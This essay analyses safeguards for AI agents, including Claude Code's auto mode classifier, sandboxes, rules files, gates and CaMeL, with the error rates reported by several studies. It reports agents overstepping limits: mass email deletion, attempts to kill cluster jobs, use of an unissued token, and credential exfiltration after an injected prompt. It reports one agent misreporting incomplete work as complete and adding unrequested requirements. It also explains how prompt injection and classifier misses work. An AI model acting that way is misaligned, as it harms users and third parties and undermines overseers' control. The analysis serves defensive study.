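Anthropic has described Claude Code's auto mode in enough detail to follow one command through it. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. Some are on his laptop, and others on a server he shares with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks out those whose names fit a pattern, and writes a command to delete them. Anthropic adapted this example from its own incident log.

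1. The harness compares the command with the fixed permission rules. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* specifies that rules to deny or to ask take effect before the classifier. A narrow rule that allows a command, such as one for a tool that tidies the layout of code, also applies. Auto mode sets aside very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.
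2. If the agent is using a tool from a built-in *allowlist*, the action runs at once. The list contains tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text.
3. If the agent is editing a file inside the project folder, the edit also runs at once. Programmers keep a history of these files, so they can review and reverse the change later.
4. Everything else goes to the action classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. In its first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no to the question of whether to block. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt, so it flags the deletion.
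5. The second stage runs only on flagged actions. The classifier receives the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Here it blocks the command, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the branches on his laptop.
6. The harness returns the refusal to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the block. The agent might delete only the branches on the laptop, or ask the programmer what he meant.
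7. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness goes back to asking the programmer for approval. If the agent is running with no screen on which to ask, the harness ends the process.

The first stage is quick and uses little enough computation to check every command, but it blocks uncertain cases and so stops many harmless commands. The slower second stage allows most of those through, and because few commands reach it, its extra reasoning adds little to the total computation. The second stage also releases some dangerous commands that the first had caught.

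The limit on repeated blocks guards against an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. Once the limit brings back the prompts, the programmer can overrule most of auto mode's refusals, so those refusals aren't floors. An always-on assistant working while its user sleeps is closer to the case with no screen. Nobody is there to approve anything, so the platform has to end the job or hold it until the user wakes up.

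### What the classifier sees

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's sentences because an agent that has gone wrong could produce a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes whatever the tools returned, including web pages and file contents, because hostile instructions usually arrive that way. If a file contains an instruction to send the company's passwords to an outside web address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier receives the agent's command but not the file. The attempt to send passwords to an outside address is enough to justify a block.

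The classifier doesn't see the agent's sentences or the tool results, so if the agent cancels a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. When Anthropic tried including the sentences and results, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overreached. When Anthropic gave it only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

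Since then, Anthropic has given the classifier more context before the agent acts: what unsaved work a command could discard, and whether code would be published to a public or private destination. Anthropic made these changes largely in response to synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

The classifier is instructed to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier examines the program, even if the command that starts it looks harmless. The instructions also define permission narrowly. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't authorize a fix, and anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

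In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but accepted consent that didn't cover the action. A user who says "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Similarly, the joinery owner's January permission covered payments that match an order, and a classifier could easily take that as consent to pay an account number she had never seen.

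Auto mode separately checks work that one agent delegates to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so a classifier that monitored only the second agent would treat every task as a user's request. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews what the second agent did before its results are returned.

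In auto mode, a separate scan checks tool results for text that seems to be an attempt at hijacking before they reach the agent. If it finds any, the harness adds a warning to the model's input and passes the result on. This warning doesn't enforce anything because the model can ignore it, and the classifier is there for cases where it does.

### Rules in the model's training

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how each company's models should behave. Both contain rules that no user is supposed to be able to override, such as a ban on helping anyone build biological weapons. Such a rule is written as an absolute floor, but it takes effect through training, which makes a model tend to follow the rule but doesn't guarantee that it will.

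Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same distinction. Training, system prompts and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do, while the environment determines what it can reach. Anthropic groups classifiers with training and prompts because they are also probabilistic. A classifier is still outside the model it checks, so it can enforce a floor, but some violations will get through.

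A model's tendency to resist hostile instructions can be very strong. In a benchmark of such instructions that Anthropic cites, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time. The rate rose to 5 to 6 percent when attackers could adapt and try 100 times. An attacker can make many attempts against an always-on assistant that reads all incoming mail.

An attack can succeed by looking like an ordinary request, as an internal exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher sent a colleague a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The colleague pasted it, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so neither the model nor a classifier that looks for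 departures from the user's wishes had a basis for stopping them.

Anthropic concluded that only limits in the agent's environment could have stopped this. A block on outgoing traffic would have stopped the message, and an agent without access to the credentials file would have had nothing to send. Both limits work without judging intent, which makes them robust in this case but means they can also block legitimate actions. The traffic block, for example, would also stop a message the user wanted to send.

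Such a limit is firmer when nothing in the system can grant an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a tired user or a persuasive prompt can cause a command to run outside it. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine that could reach only the folders the user had chosen, and nothing in it could let a command run outside. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine because the whole product was unusable when the machine failed to start, but the code that the agent runs stays inside.

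### An instruction that did not hold

Written instructions are weaker than training in that they can disappear. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directed work on AI alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent working on her email to confirm before acting, but it deleted hundreds of messages. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary in an incident database, adds that she tried repeatedly to stop the agent remotely and then had to intervene in person.

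Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction when it compressed a long history to save space. Her conjecture is plausible, since Ding and colleagues warn that condensing can drop details that a later action needs. But a model can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its input, and the deleted mail doesn't show which happened.

The remedy is the same whichever explanation is right. Yue's rule existed only as text, so the mailbox carried out the agent's delete commands. If the agent's login had allowed it to read and label mail but not delete it, the same mistake would have produced only error messages. Anthropic offers this kind of limit for files in Cowork, where the agent can be allowed to read and write files in a folder but not delete them. Yue could have removed such a restriction on her own machine at any time, so it wouldn't have been a floor in the strict sense, but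 it would have been enough to stop the agent from deleting her mail.

Her attempts to stop the agent point to a related weakness. A message telling an agent to stop is also just text in its input unless the harness, the program that runs the agent's commands, recognizes it and halts the loop, so an off switch has to act on the harness.

### A rules file and a gate

Programmers often put instructions for agents in a *rules file*, a text file kept with the project's code that the agent reads before it starts. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested such a file alongside a *gate*, a filter that uses no language model and blocks any request on a fixed list. Dhuri, an independent researcher, published the hypotheses and analysis code before running any tests, and switched off the agents' own permission prompts.

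The coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) faced the temptations in four sets of tasks. In the first, the approved route to a service rejected the request, but an old route marked "do not use" would have let the agent finish the task. In the second, the agent's access token didn't work, but a nearby file contained a more powerful one, along with directions for a destructive shortcut. The third contained a hidden instruction to send the token to another address. The fourth included a recommendation to use a made-up software package that the task didn't need. Each set had 15 runs with no file, 15 with the rules file, and 15 with a neutral file of about the same length.

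With the gate in place, agents made prohibited requests in 3 of 45 runs without the file and in 2 of 45 with it. OpenCode was the agent in all five runs, and the gate blocked all 11 of its prohibited requests. Without the gate, under the neutral file, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

Dhuri draws no conclusion about whether the file changed what agents did at any of the four boundaries. The plan required at least 20 runs per group, and there were only 15. Because of a scripting mistake, the runs with no file and with the rules file in the three sets involving the service took place only behind the gate, so nobody can tell how many of those agents would have succeeded without the gate. Dhuri is right not to draw a conclusion, because if the true rates were 3 in 45 and 2 in 45, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 1,700 runs in each group.

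One smaller result suggests that the file had some influence. It included a rule that agents must never use a credential they hadn't been given for the task. OpenCode used the powerful token in all five runs of the destructive set without the file, but the token reached the service in none of the five runs with it. In one of the runs with the file, though, the agent tried seven times to use the destructive shortcut, once with an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate stopped it. The rule was in the agent's input throughout that run, so compression hadn't removed it.

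On ordinary programming tasks, the file had an effect Dhuri hadn't planned. A fourth agent, Gemini CLI, also took part in these tasks. One line in the file required a unique key from the caller for certain operations, so that a repeated request wouldn't, for example, charge a customer twice. Another told agents to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex CLI applied the first line to operations the tasks didn't include, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests had passed. With the same file, the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

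Codex CLI's reading was defensible, since the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest interpretation of any ambiguous requirement. But four agents given the same page didn't all do the same thing. If the joinery's owner moved her instructions to an assistant that runs on another company's model, she would have to check again how they were followed in practice, whereas a gate treats a request the same way whichever model sends it.

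But a gate can block only what someone has listed. Dhuri could list each forbidden route in advance because he had built the service. The owner can block unfamiliar account numbers in the same way, but not padded invoices from a supplier she knows.

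## Whether fixed floors reduce usefulness

A floor that blocks every request on a fixed list will sometimes block one the user wanted. There is a short argument that such a floor can never make an assistant more useful.

1. A floor takes options away from the assistant and adds none.
2. The assistant chooses the option that is best for its user.
3. The best option on a list is at least as good as the best option on a shorter version of the same list.
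4. A floor therefore can't make the user better off, and it makes her worse off whenever it removes the option that was best for her.

In symbols, let B be all the actions open to the assistant, A the smaller set that the floor permits, and U(a) the value of action a to the user. Because every action in A is also in B,

max U(a) over A ≤ max U(a) over B

For a perfect agent, the inequality holds as long as nobody else reacts to the floor. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, pointed out that people can gain by giving up options that others would exploit. An extortionist, for example, has little reason to threaten a firm whose assistant can't pay strangers. But the argument's main weakness is its assumption that the assistant chooses what is best for the user. The argument also covers only the user's interests and depends on her delegating the same work with or without the floor.

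### An assistant that orders too much

Economists call a similar problem *delegation*. An employer leaves a decision to someone who knows more about it but wants something slightly different. She can't tie pay to the quality of each decision, so she can only control which choices to allow. Holmström (1984) set out this problem in *On the Theory of Delegation*, and Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, worked out the best set of permitted choices under more general conditions.

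Suppose the joinery's assistant orders plywood. The firm needs between 0 and 100 sheets a month, with every amount equally likely. The owner has no time to work out the exact need from the order book. The assistant can, but it always orders 20 sheets too many because it puts too much weight on never running out. Suppose also that the harm from a wrong order grows with the square of the error, so an error of 20 sheets is four times as bad as an error of 10.

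| Arrangement | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The assistant orders whatever it likes | 400 |
| The owner orders 50 sheets every month | 833 |
| The assistant chooses, but never more than 80 sheets | 293 |
| The assistant chooses, but never more than 50 sheets | 563 |

The cap of 80 works better than full freedom, and it doesn't make any order worse. When the firm needs 60 sheets or fewer, the assistant orders 20 too many, as it would without the cap. When the firm needs 70, the assistant orders 80, which is only 10 too many. When the firm needs 100, the order is 20 short, which is as bad as 20 too many.

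If the assistant habitually orders b sheets too many, where b is at most 50, the best cap in this example is 100 − b. When b is zero, the best cap is 100, which is the same as no cap, so the fewer-options argument holds for a perfect agent. The further the assistant's choices are from the owner's wishes, the tighter the cap should be. But a cap in the wrong place does damage. A cap of 50 sheets makes the average result worse than full freedom because it blocks many orders the firm needs.

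An assistant's mistakes are rarely as regular as 20 extra sheets. It may misread an email or follow a fraudster's instructions. As in the model, though, a limit helps where the assistant's choices beyond it are worse, on average, than the choices it falls back on. That is very likely true of payments to unknown accounts above a certain size.

### What the user hands over and who else pays

A fixed floor can make an assistant more useful, because its owner may then permit many more actions than the floor forbids. Owners decide how much to delegate partly by imagining the worst that could happen. An owner may deny the assistant access to her bank account if it could send the whole balance to a stranger, but let it pay her regular suppliers if the platform blocks such transfers.

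There is little evidence that people hand more over to an assistant because a limit is fixed. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode, Claude Code's action classifier, because approval prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. That is a customer's story on the vendor's own site, and it shows only that engineers accepted a check that interrupts them less. Fixed limits could also lead people to hand over less. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that users who keep running into wrong refusals may disable the safeguard or grant broader permissions. Users can't disable a fixed floor, but they could respond to wrong refusals by taking their work elsewhere.

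Floors can also protect people other than the user. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier stopped the commands. The user may not have owned any of those jobs, and a limit that slowed her down a little could still have been worth it to the company. Under the fewer-options argument, which is based only on her convenience, that limit would be a pure loss.

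### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgment

If some limits are worthwhile, the platform has to choose their form. It can write a precise rule in advance, such as a ban on unapproved payments to new accounts, or it can have a classifier judge each action against a general instruction to block anything irreversible and unauthorized.

Lawmakers have the same choice. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, distinguishes a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from a *standard*, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers decide what a rule means before anyone acts, while a court decides afterward what a standard means, such as which speeds were excessive. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are better where the same situation comes up often, and standards where situations are rare and varied.

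Suppose writing and testing the rule about new accounts costs $100, and its occasional wrong decisions cost an average of 10 cents per payment. Judging each payment individually instead costs 50 cents in attention and 5 cents in mistakes. The rule then saves 45 cents per payment and recovers the $100 after about 222 payments. That would take the joinery eleven months at 20 invoices a month, but a platform with 100,000 such customers would process that many within minutes.

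This favors platform rules, but a platform's customers differ. A firm that takes on a new supplier every day would run into the rule constantly. If the rule's mistakes cost that firm 60 cents per payment, the rule would never be worth having there, however little the platform spent writing it. Kaplow points out that a rule needn't be simple, so the platform could narrow it, for example to payments over €3,000 where the account number came from an unfamiliar address. Each refinement takes more work to write and test. Cases that nobody can describe in advance have to be judged at the time of the action, and how well that works depends on how often the judgment is wrong.

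### The error rates of one classifier

Auto mode is the most thoroughly measured judgment of this kind. Users can leave it, so it isn't a floor, but a floor built the same way would make the same mistakes. The *false block rate* is the share of harmless actions a safeguard blocks, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful or unauthorized actions it lets through.

In March 2026 Anthropic published figures on how often its classifier wrongly blocked actions and how often it missed ones it should have blocked. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent, or about 40. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, it missed 17 percent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised, it missed 5.7 percent.

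The classifier's first stage alone would wrongly block 8.5 percent of the employees' actions and miss 6.6 percent of the overreaching ones. Adding the second stage makes wrongful blocks far less common but more than doubles the misses.

The following month, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published the first independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. The requests covered four routine jobs in running software: deleting old branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old files. Claude Code made 253 changes in carrying them out. The classifier and the fixed rules around it failed to block 81.0 percent of the unauthorized changes. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts behind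 that figure.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Authorized | 22 | 89 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 204 | 253 |

The 22 wrongly blocked actions make a false block rate of 19.8 percent, about 50 times the rate that Anthropic found.

### Why the two tests disagree

Part of the gap comes from actions the classifier never checked. Auto mode exempts edits inside the project folder on the assumption that dangerous actions run as commands. But when the usual command-line tool for a job was missing, the agents often got the same result by editing a file. Of the 253 changes, 93 were edits of this kind, and the published figures imply that 51 of those were unauthorized. These edits raised the overall miss rate, but the classifier also did poorly on the 160 actions it checked, missing 70.3 percent of the unauthorized ones and wrongly blocking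 31.9 percent of the rest.

Most of the remaining gap comes from how hard the cases were. Most of what Anthropic's employees ask for in a day is clearly within what they have authorized, so a classifier can judge nearly all of it correctly. Ji and colleagues instead put authorized and unauthorized targets side by side and described them vaguely. They attribute the gap to this difference in workload and don't claim that the results contradict each other. Caution in high-risk settings also contributed to the false blocks. According to Machine Heart, auto mode wrongly blocked 9.2 percent of harmless actions in low-risk settings and 34.8 percent in high-risk ones. Auto mode was also better at catching bulk changes than a precise change to a single wrong target.

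The two tests have different weaknesses. Anthropic's 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest kind to catch. In the stress test, a Claude model labeled the actions as authorized or not and people checked its labels, but reasonable people can disagree about what a deliberately vague request authorizes.

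An always-on assistant probably falls between the two. Most of what it does is routine, like the work of Anthropic's employees. But its owner may have given it one vague instruction months ago, such as "handle supplier invoices from now on". In that respect, its situation resembles the stress test.

### Apollo's retest

Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since these tests. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked. After Anthropic updated the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never received. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

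The hidden set makes this better evidence than a vendor's test on familiar cases. But it doesn't show how much ordinary work the classifier blocks, because Anthropic reported no false block rate alongside these figures. A classifier can lower its miss rate by getting better at telling attacks from ordinary work, or just by blocking more of everything. Anthropic also warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7 percent isn't a miss rate for everyday use.

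The figure for one customer, Gusto, also doesn't show how many blocks were useful. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier was catching real problems without slowing legitimate work. But at a false block rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10 percent chance of a block. Telling useful blocks from false ones would require knowing how long the sessions were and what the classifier blocked in them.

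### A two-dollar task

To compare the two kinds of error, they need a common unit. Suppose a task consists of one action and is worth $2 to the user. Without a floor, it does harm with a probability of 0.002, or twice in a thousand times, and each harmful action costs $500. With V for the value, p for the chance of harm, L for the loss, f for the false block rate and m for the miss rate, the average value per task is approximately

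V × (1 − f) − p × m × L

Without a floor, f is 0 and m is 1, so a task is worth 2 − 0.002 × 500 = $1.00.

| Floor | f | m | Value of completed tasks | Average loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Anthropic's rates, both stages | 0.4% | 17% | $1.99 | $0.17 | $1.82 |
| Anthropic's rates, first stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | $1.83 | $0.07 | $1.76 |
| Stress test's rates | 19.8% | 81.0% | $1.60 | $0.81 | $0.79 |

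The same design raises the value of the task by 82 cents at one set of error rates and lowers it by 21 cents at the other. A floor helps when the harm that it prevents outweighs the work that it blocks:

p × (1 − m) × L > f × V

With Anthropic's rates, the floor prevents 83 cents of harm and blocks less than a cent's worth of work. It would be worth having even if only one task in 52,000 did $500 of harm. With the stress test's rates, it prevents 19 cents of harm and blocks 40 cents' worth of work.

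The stakes also determine how strict the classifier should be. If a harmful action costs $500, using both stages is better than using the first alone. Above about $780, the first stage alone is better, even though it blocks twenty times as many harmless actions. A platform could therefore run a strict check on payments and a lenient one on calendar entries.

The formula can also quantify the claim that users delegate more when a floor is in place. Without a floor, this task is worth delegating only if the chance of harm is below 0.4 percent. With Anthropic's rates, that limit rises to about 2.3 percent, so the user could delegate work nearly six times as risky. With the stress test's rates, the limit stays just under 0.4 percent, so the floor would not make any riskier task worth delegating and would reduce the value of delegating safe ones.

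The table assumes that a false block loses the whole $2. Anthropic says that a wrong refusal usually leads to a single retry, after which the agent finds another way. Even at the stress test's rates, the floor is worth having as long as a false block costs less than about 96 cents. Retrying is easy when a programmer asks for tidier code, since there are many ways to write it. But an agent paying an invoice overnight has no other way to do it, because the owner is asleep and the supplier has one bank account, so a false block costs as much as a day's delay. Longer jobs are also more likely to run into a false block. A job of 20 actions avoids one 92 percent of the time at a rate of 0.4 percent, but only about 1 percent of the time at 19.8 percent.

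Finally, suppose other people bear the entire $500 loss. With Anthropic's rates, the user loses 0.8 cents per task to false blocks and gains nothing, so she would switch the check off if she could. Everyone else would then lose 83 cents per task. This is the clearest case for a limit that the user can't remove, and it holds even if she is careful.

### Twenty-five percent more pull requests

Anthropic also says that, among Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25 percent more *pull requests* (proposed changes to a shared body of code).

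These users chose auto mode, and people who choose a faster mode may already have been faster. Suppose that before auto mode existed, a company's keen AI users shipped ten pull requests a week and everyone else shipped eight. If the keen users switch to auto mode and nobody's output changes, auto mode users will ship 25 percent more than everyone else, even though the mode had no effect. Pull requests are also a rough measure of output, since a developer can split the same work into more of them.

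Even if the whole 25 percent were real, it would show that an automated classifier gets in the way less than constant approval prompts do, which is plausible, but not that a limit makes an agent more productive than it would be with no check. Anthropic could separate the effect of auto mode from the habits of its users by switching it on for randomly chosen teams. Its rollout came close to such an experiment, because auto mode became the default on some plans in August but not yet on others.

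### Task success with safeguards on and off

Testing the same task with a safeguard on and off avoids the selection problem. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* with six programming harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same model. They wrote 23 tasks and planted attacks in each one, such as a maintenance note that listed deleting a database table as a required step. They used fixed checks to measure how much of the legitimate work the agent did and how many attacks succeeded.

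| Safeguard | Work checks passed, off → on | Attack checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| List of forbidden commands | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |
| Limits on file locations | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| Permissions for external tools | 73.3% → 73.9% | 82.2% → 54.2% |

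The losses occurred because the limits blocked capabilities that the tasks needed. With network isolation on, agents passed 162 fewer work checks, and 161 of those needed the network. Passes on checks of code that ran locally went from 437 to 436 out of 480. Read-only mode caused the largest losses because many of the tasks consisted of changing files.

Agents did more of the legitimate work when some commands were forbidden, which contradicts the argument that having fewer options makes them less useful. Of the 29 extra checks they passed, 15 came from reports that would otherwise have contained a secret signing key. Planted instructions had led the agents to copy the key into the reports users had asked for, which ruined them, so blocking the attack also saved the task.

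This gain is probably much smaller in ordinary use. Every task contained an attack, so an agent without safeguards was always working in a sabotaged environment. Without an attack, a list of forbidden commands has no sabotage to prevent and can only obstruct the agent's work. Zhu and colleagues also counted checks passed, not tasks finished. An agent that passes nine checks out of ten may still have produced something useless, so a drop from 90.9 to 66.4 percent could mean many more failed tasks than it seems to.

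How much a safeguard reduces usefulness depends partly on the harness. Zhu and colleagues also compared automatic approval of every action with a separate model that reviewed the agents' permission requests. The reviewer and its criteria were the same in Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. In Gemini CLI, the reviewer cut attack success from 100 to 3.3 percent, and the work score fell from 96.9 to 94.6 percent. In Qwen Code, it cut attack success from 90 percent to zero, but the work score fell from 94.6 to 50.0 percent.

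### A rent increase that arrives by letter

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that takes a stricter approach to attacks. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails and documents. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks this against a policy before every action. Text in an email can't add a step to the program. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents under attack, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, against 84 percent for the same kind of agent without protection. That seven-point loss is modest for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack.

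The average does not show which tasks fail. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined one AgentDojo task in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment to match. The notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200. CaMeL refused the correct change, probably because the new amount came from a document that an attacker could have written. Progent, which has a model list the permitted actions for each task, allowed the correct change but would also have allowed three wrong amounts. Auto mode allowed the correct amount and refused both of the wrong amounts for which it gave a decision.

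The joinery's invoices pose the same difficulty. The correct price comes from a supplier's email, which is also where a fraudster would put false details. A floor that stopped all outside text from influencing a payment would have prevented the April fraud, but it would also stop the assistant from paying most bills.

Sharma and colleagues built their test to measure what a defense would have allowed if the agent had tried it. From 97 AgentDojo tasks they generated 10,471 possible actions, some of which the tasks needed and most of which they didn't. Their measure of *leakage* is the share of unneeded actions that a defense would allow, weighted by harm:

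leakage = total weight of unneeded actions allowed ÷ total weight of all unneeded actions

An unneeded read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that affects other people or money has a weight of 27. Two of the five defenses had almost equal leakage, less than 0.009 apart, yet the one with slightly less leakage finished 37 percentage points more tasks. So a safeguard that blocks more work isn't necessarily safer. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27 percent of the labels, and the rest follow from rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote, but the 37-point gap in finished tasks doesn't depend on the labels.

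### Recognizing valid permission

Much of the usefulness lost to a fixed floor comes from blocking actions that are harmful without permission but proper with it, such as refunding a customer. Jing and colleagues tested whether safeguards can distinguish permitted from unpermitted actions by keeping the action the same and changing only the evidence of permission. In one version of a scenario, an employee currently has the right to issue a refund, and in another, someone has revoked that right. A safeguard that always allows refunds, or always blocks them, gets half the cases wrong.

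Two of the eight safeguards they tested were right in all 160 of these cases. One was Qwen3.5-27B, a general model with the policy in its instructions, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model made for this kind of work. On 1,215 requests from public examples of access rules, where software had determined the right answers, their results differed.

| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Lawful requests approved, of 767 |
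|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Both must approve | 0 | 586 |

The specialized model scored perfectly on one test, but on another it wrongly refused 174 of the lawful requests, almost a quarter. In one case it denied an employee access to an expense claim she had submitted herself, because her right to see it was implied by two other rights but not stated directly.

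Requiring both reviewers to approve removed the only wrong approval, but also 171 lawful ones. In the two-dollar task, with two unauthorized requests in every thousand and a cost of $2 for each lost request, the second reviewer would be worth adding only if an unauthorized action cost around $100,000. That estimate is rough because it rests on a single prevented error, but adding a layer can clearly reduce usefulness far more than it improves safety. By contrast, when Jing and colleagues put Qwen3.5-27B behind a smaller, weaker model, the combination removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and only eight lawful ones.

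The system blocked some actions only because the reviewer gave no usable answer. This happened in 117 to 124 of 160 cases when Jing and colleagues asked a small model for a detailed review in a fixed format. In one run, this reviewer let through no forbidden actions, but it also let through only 10 of 80 lawful ones. After the researchers forced the output into the right format, the same model still let through no forbidden actions in that run, and it approved 71 of the 80 lawful ones. A platform that counts only the actions its floor has blocked could miss this kind of failure and conclude that the reviewer was strict.

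### Judging an action by its effects

A better-informed safeguard can reduce misses and false blocks at the same time. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, an approver that runs each command in an isolated container with no network access and records what it does. A model then compares those effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

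The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command.

| Information given to the same approving model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
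| The same, plus the effects observed (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without evidence of a command's effects, the model could be safe only by treating every command as suspect. When it could see what a command had done, it approved nearly all of the harmless twins. Dangerous tasks also ended in a safe, finished result more often, in 60.8 percent of cases compared with 44.1 percent when the model saw only the conversation. The extra step added about half a second to each command the approver allowed.

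On 682 more varied programming tasks, Caper cut the share that ended in harm from 19.7 to 6.7 percent. But the agent also finished fewer tasks safely, 48.6 percent, down from 57.4 percent with no approval, and it declined or stopped to ask more often.

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on the same tasks, and 14.8 percent ended in harm while 44.0 percent finished safely. These figures aren't directly comparable with the run without approval, because auto mode ran inside Claude Code and the other agent didn't, and the classifier used an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code and kept the same models, harm fell to 10.0 percent and safe completion rose slightly, to 45.5 percent.

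Rehearsing an action works only if somebody can undo it. Restoring a container to its earlier state recovers a deleted file but doesn't reverse a bank transfer. So the platform would have to gather evidence about the joinery's payments before the money leaves, by checking whether the firm has paid that account before and whether the name on it matches the supplier's.

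## When a working platform still fails to oversee its agents

A platform that checks account numbers can stop a fraudulent payment only if the payment passes through its software, its list of past accounts is accurate, and the check is running. Some assistants run without a platform, and some platforms have business reasons to overlook problems. But even a platform that tries to oversee its agents can fail, because its oversight depends on five conditions.

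1. It sees the action.
2. It judges the action correctly.
3. It knows which permissions are still valid.
4. It can stop the action before the harm is irreversible.
5. The real settings of its systems match what it believes them to be.

All five conditions have to hold for the platform to stop a harmful action, so their probabilities multiply. If each holds 95 percent of the time when the ones before it do, the platform stops 0.95^5, or 77 percent, of harmful actions. Perfect judgment would raise that only to 81 percent. A platform that monitored only half of its agents' harmful actions could stop at most half of them, however well it did everything else.

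The best-documented failures come from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. The incidents show how even skilled and willing overseers can lose track of their agents. But they can't be used to estimate how often an assistant that pays invoices will misbehave, because both companies had left out safeguards that their customers get so that they could measure what the models could do.

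### Work that leaves the platform

Suppose the joinery's assistant orders €60 worth of hinges from a supplier's agent, which books delivery through a carrier's agent. The carrier's agent reports that the cheap van is full, the supplier's agent switches to a €180 express delivery, and the assistant accepts the new total because it is far below €3,000. The joinery's platform records an order and an acceptance, both within the rules, and the other two companies' records look just as orderly.

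Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that failures can arise between agents where no single organization's controls reach. They sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. An organization that governs every agent in a system can act on all of them. When several organizations deploy agents under agreed rules, none can act on every agent, and their incentives may conflict. The open internet has no central authority. An always-on assistant can pass through all three settings in one errand, reading the firm's calendar, ordering on a marketplace and then exchanging emails with an agent nobody can identify. The framework identifies who could act on each kind of failure, and where nobody can, but it doesn't measure how often failures happen.

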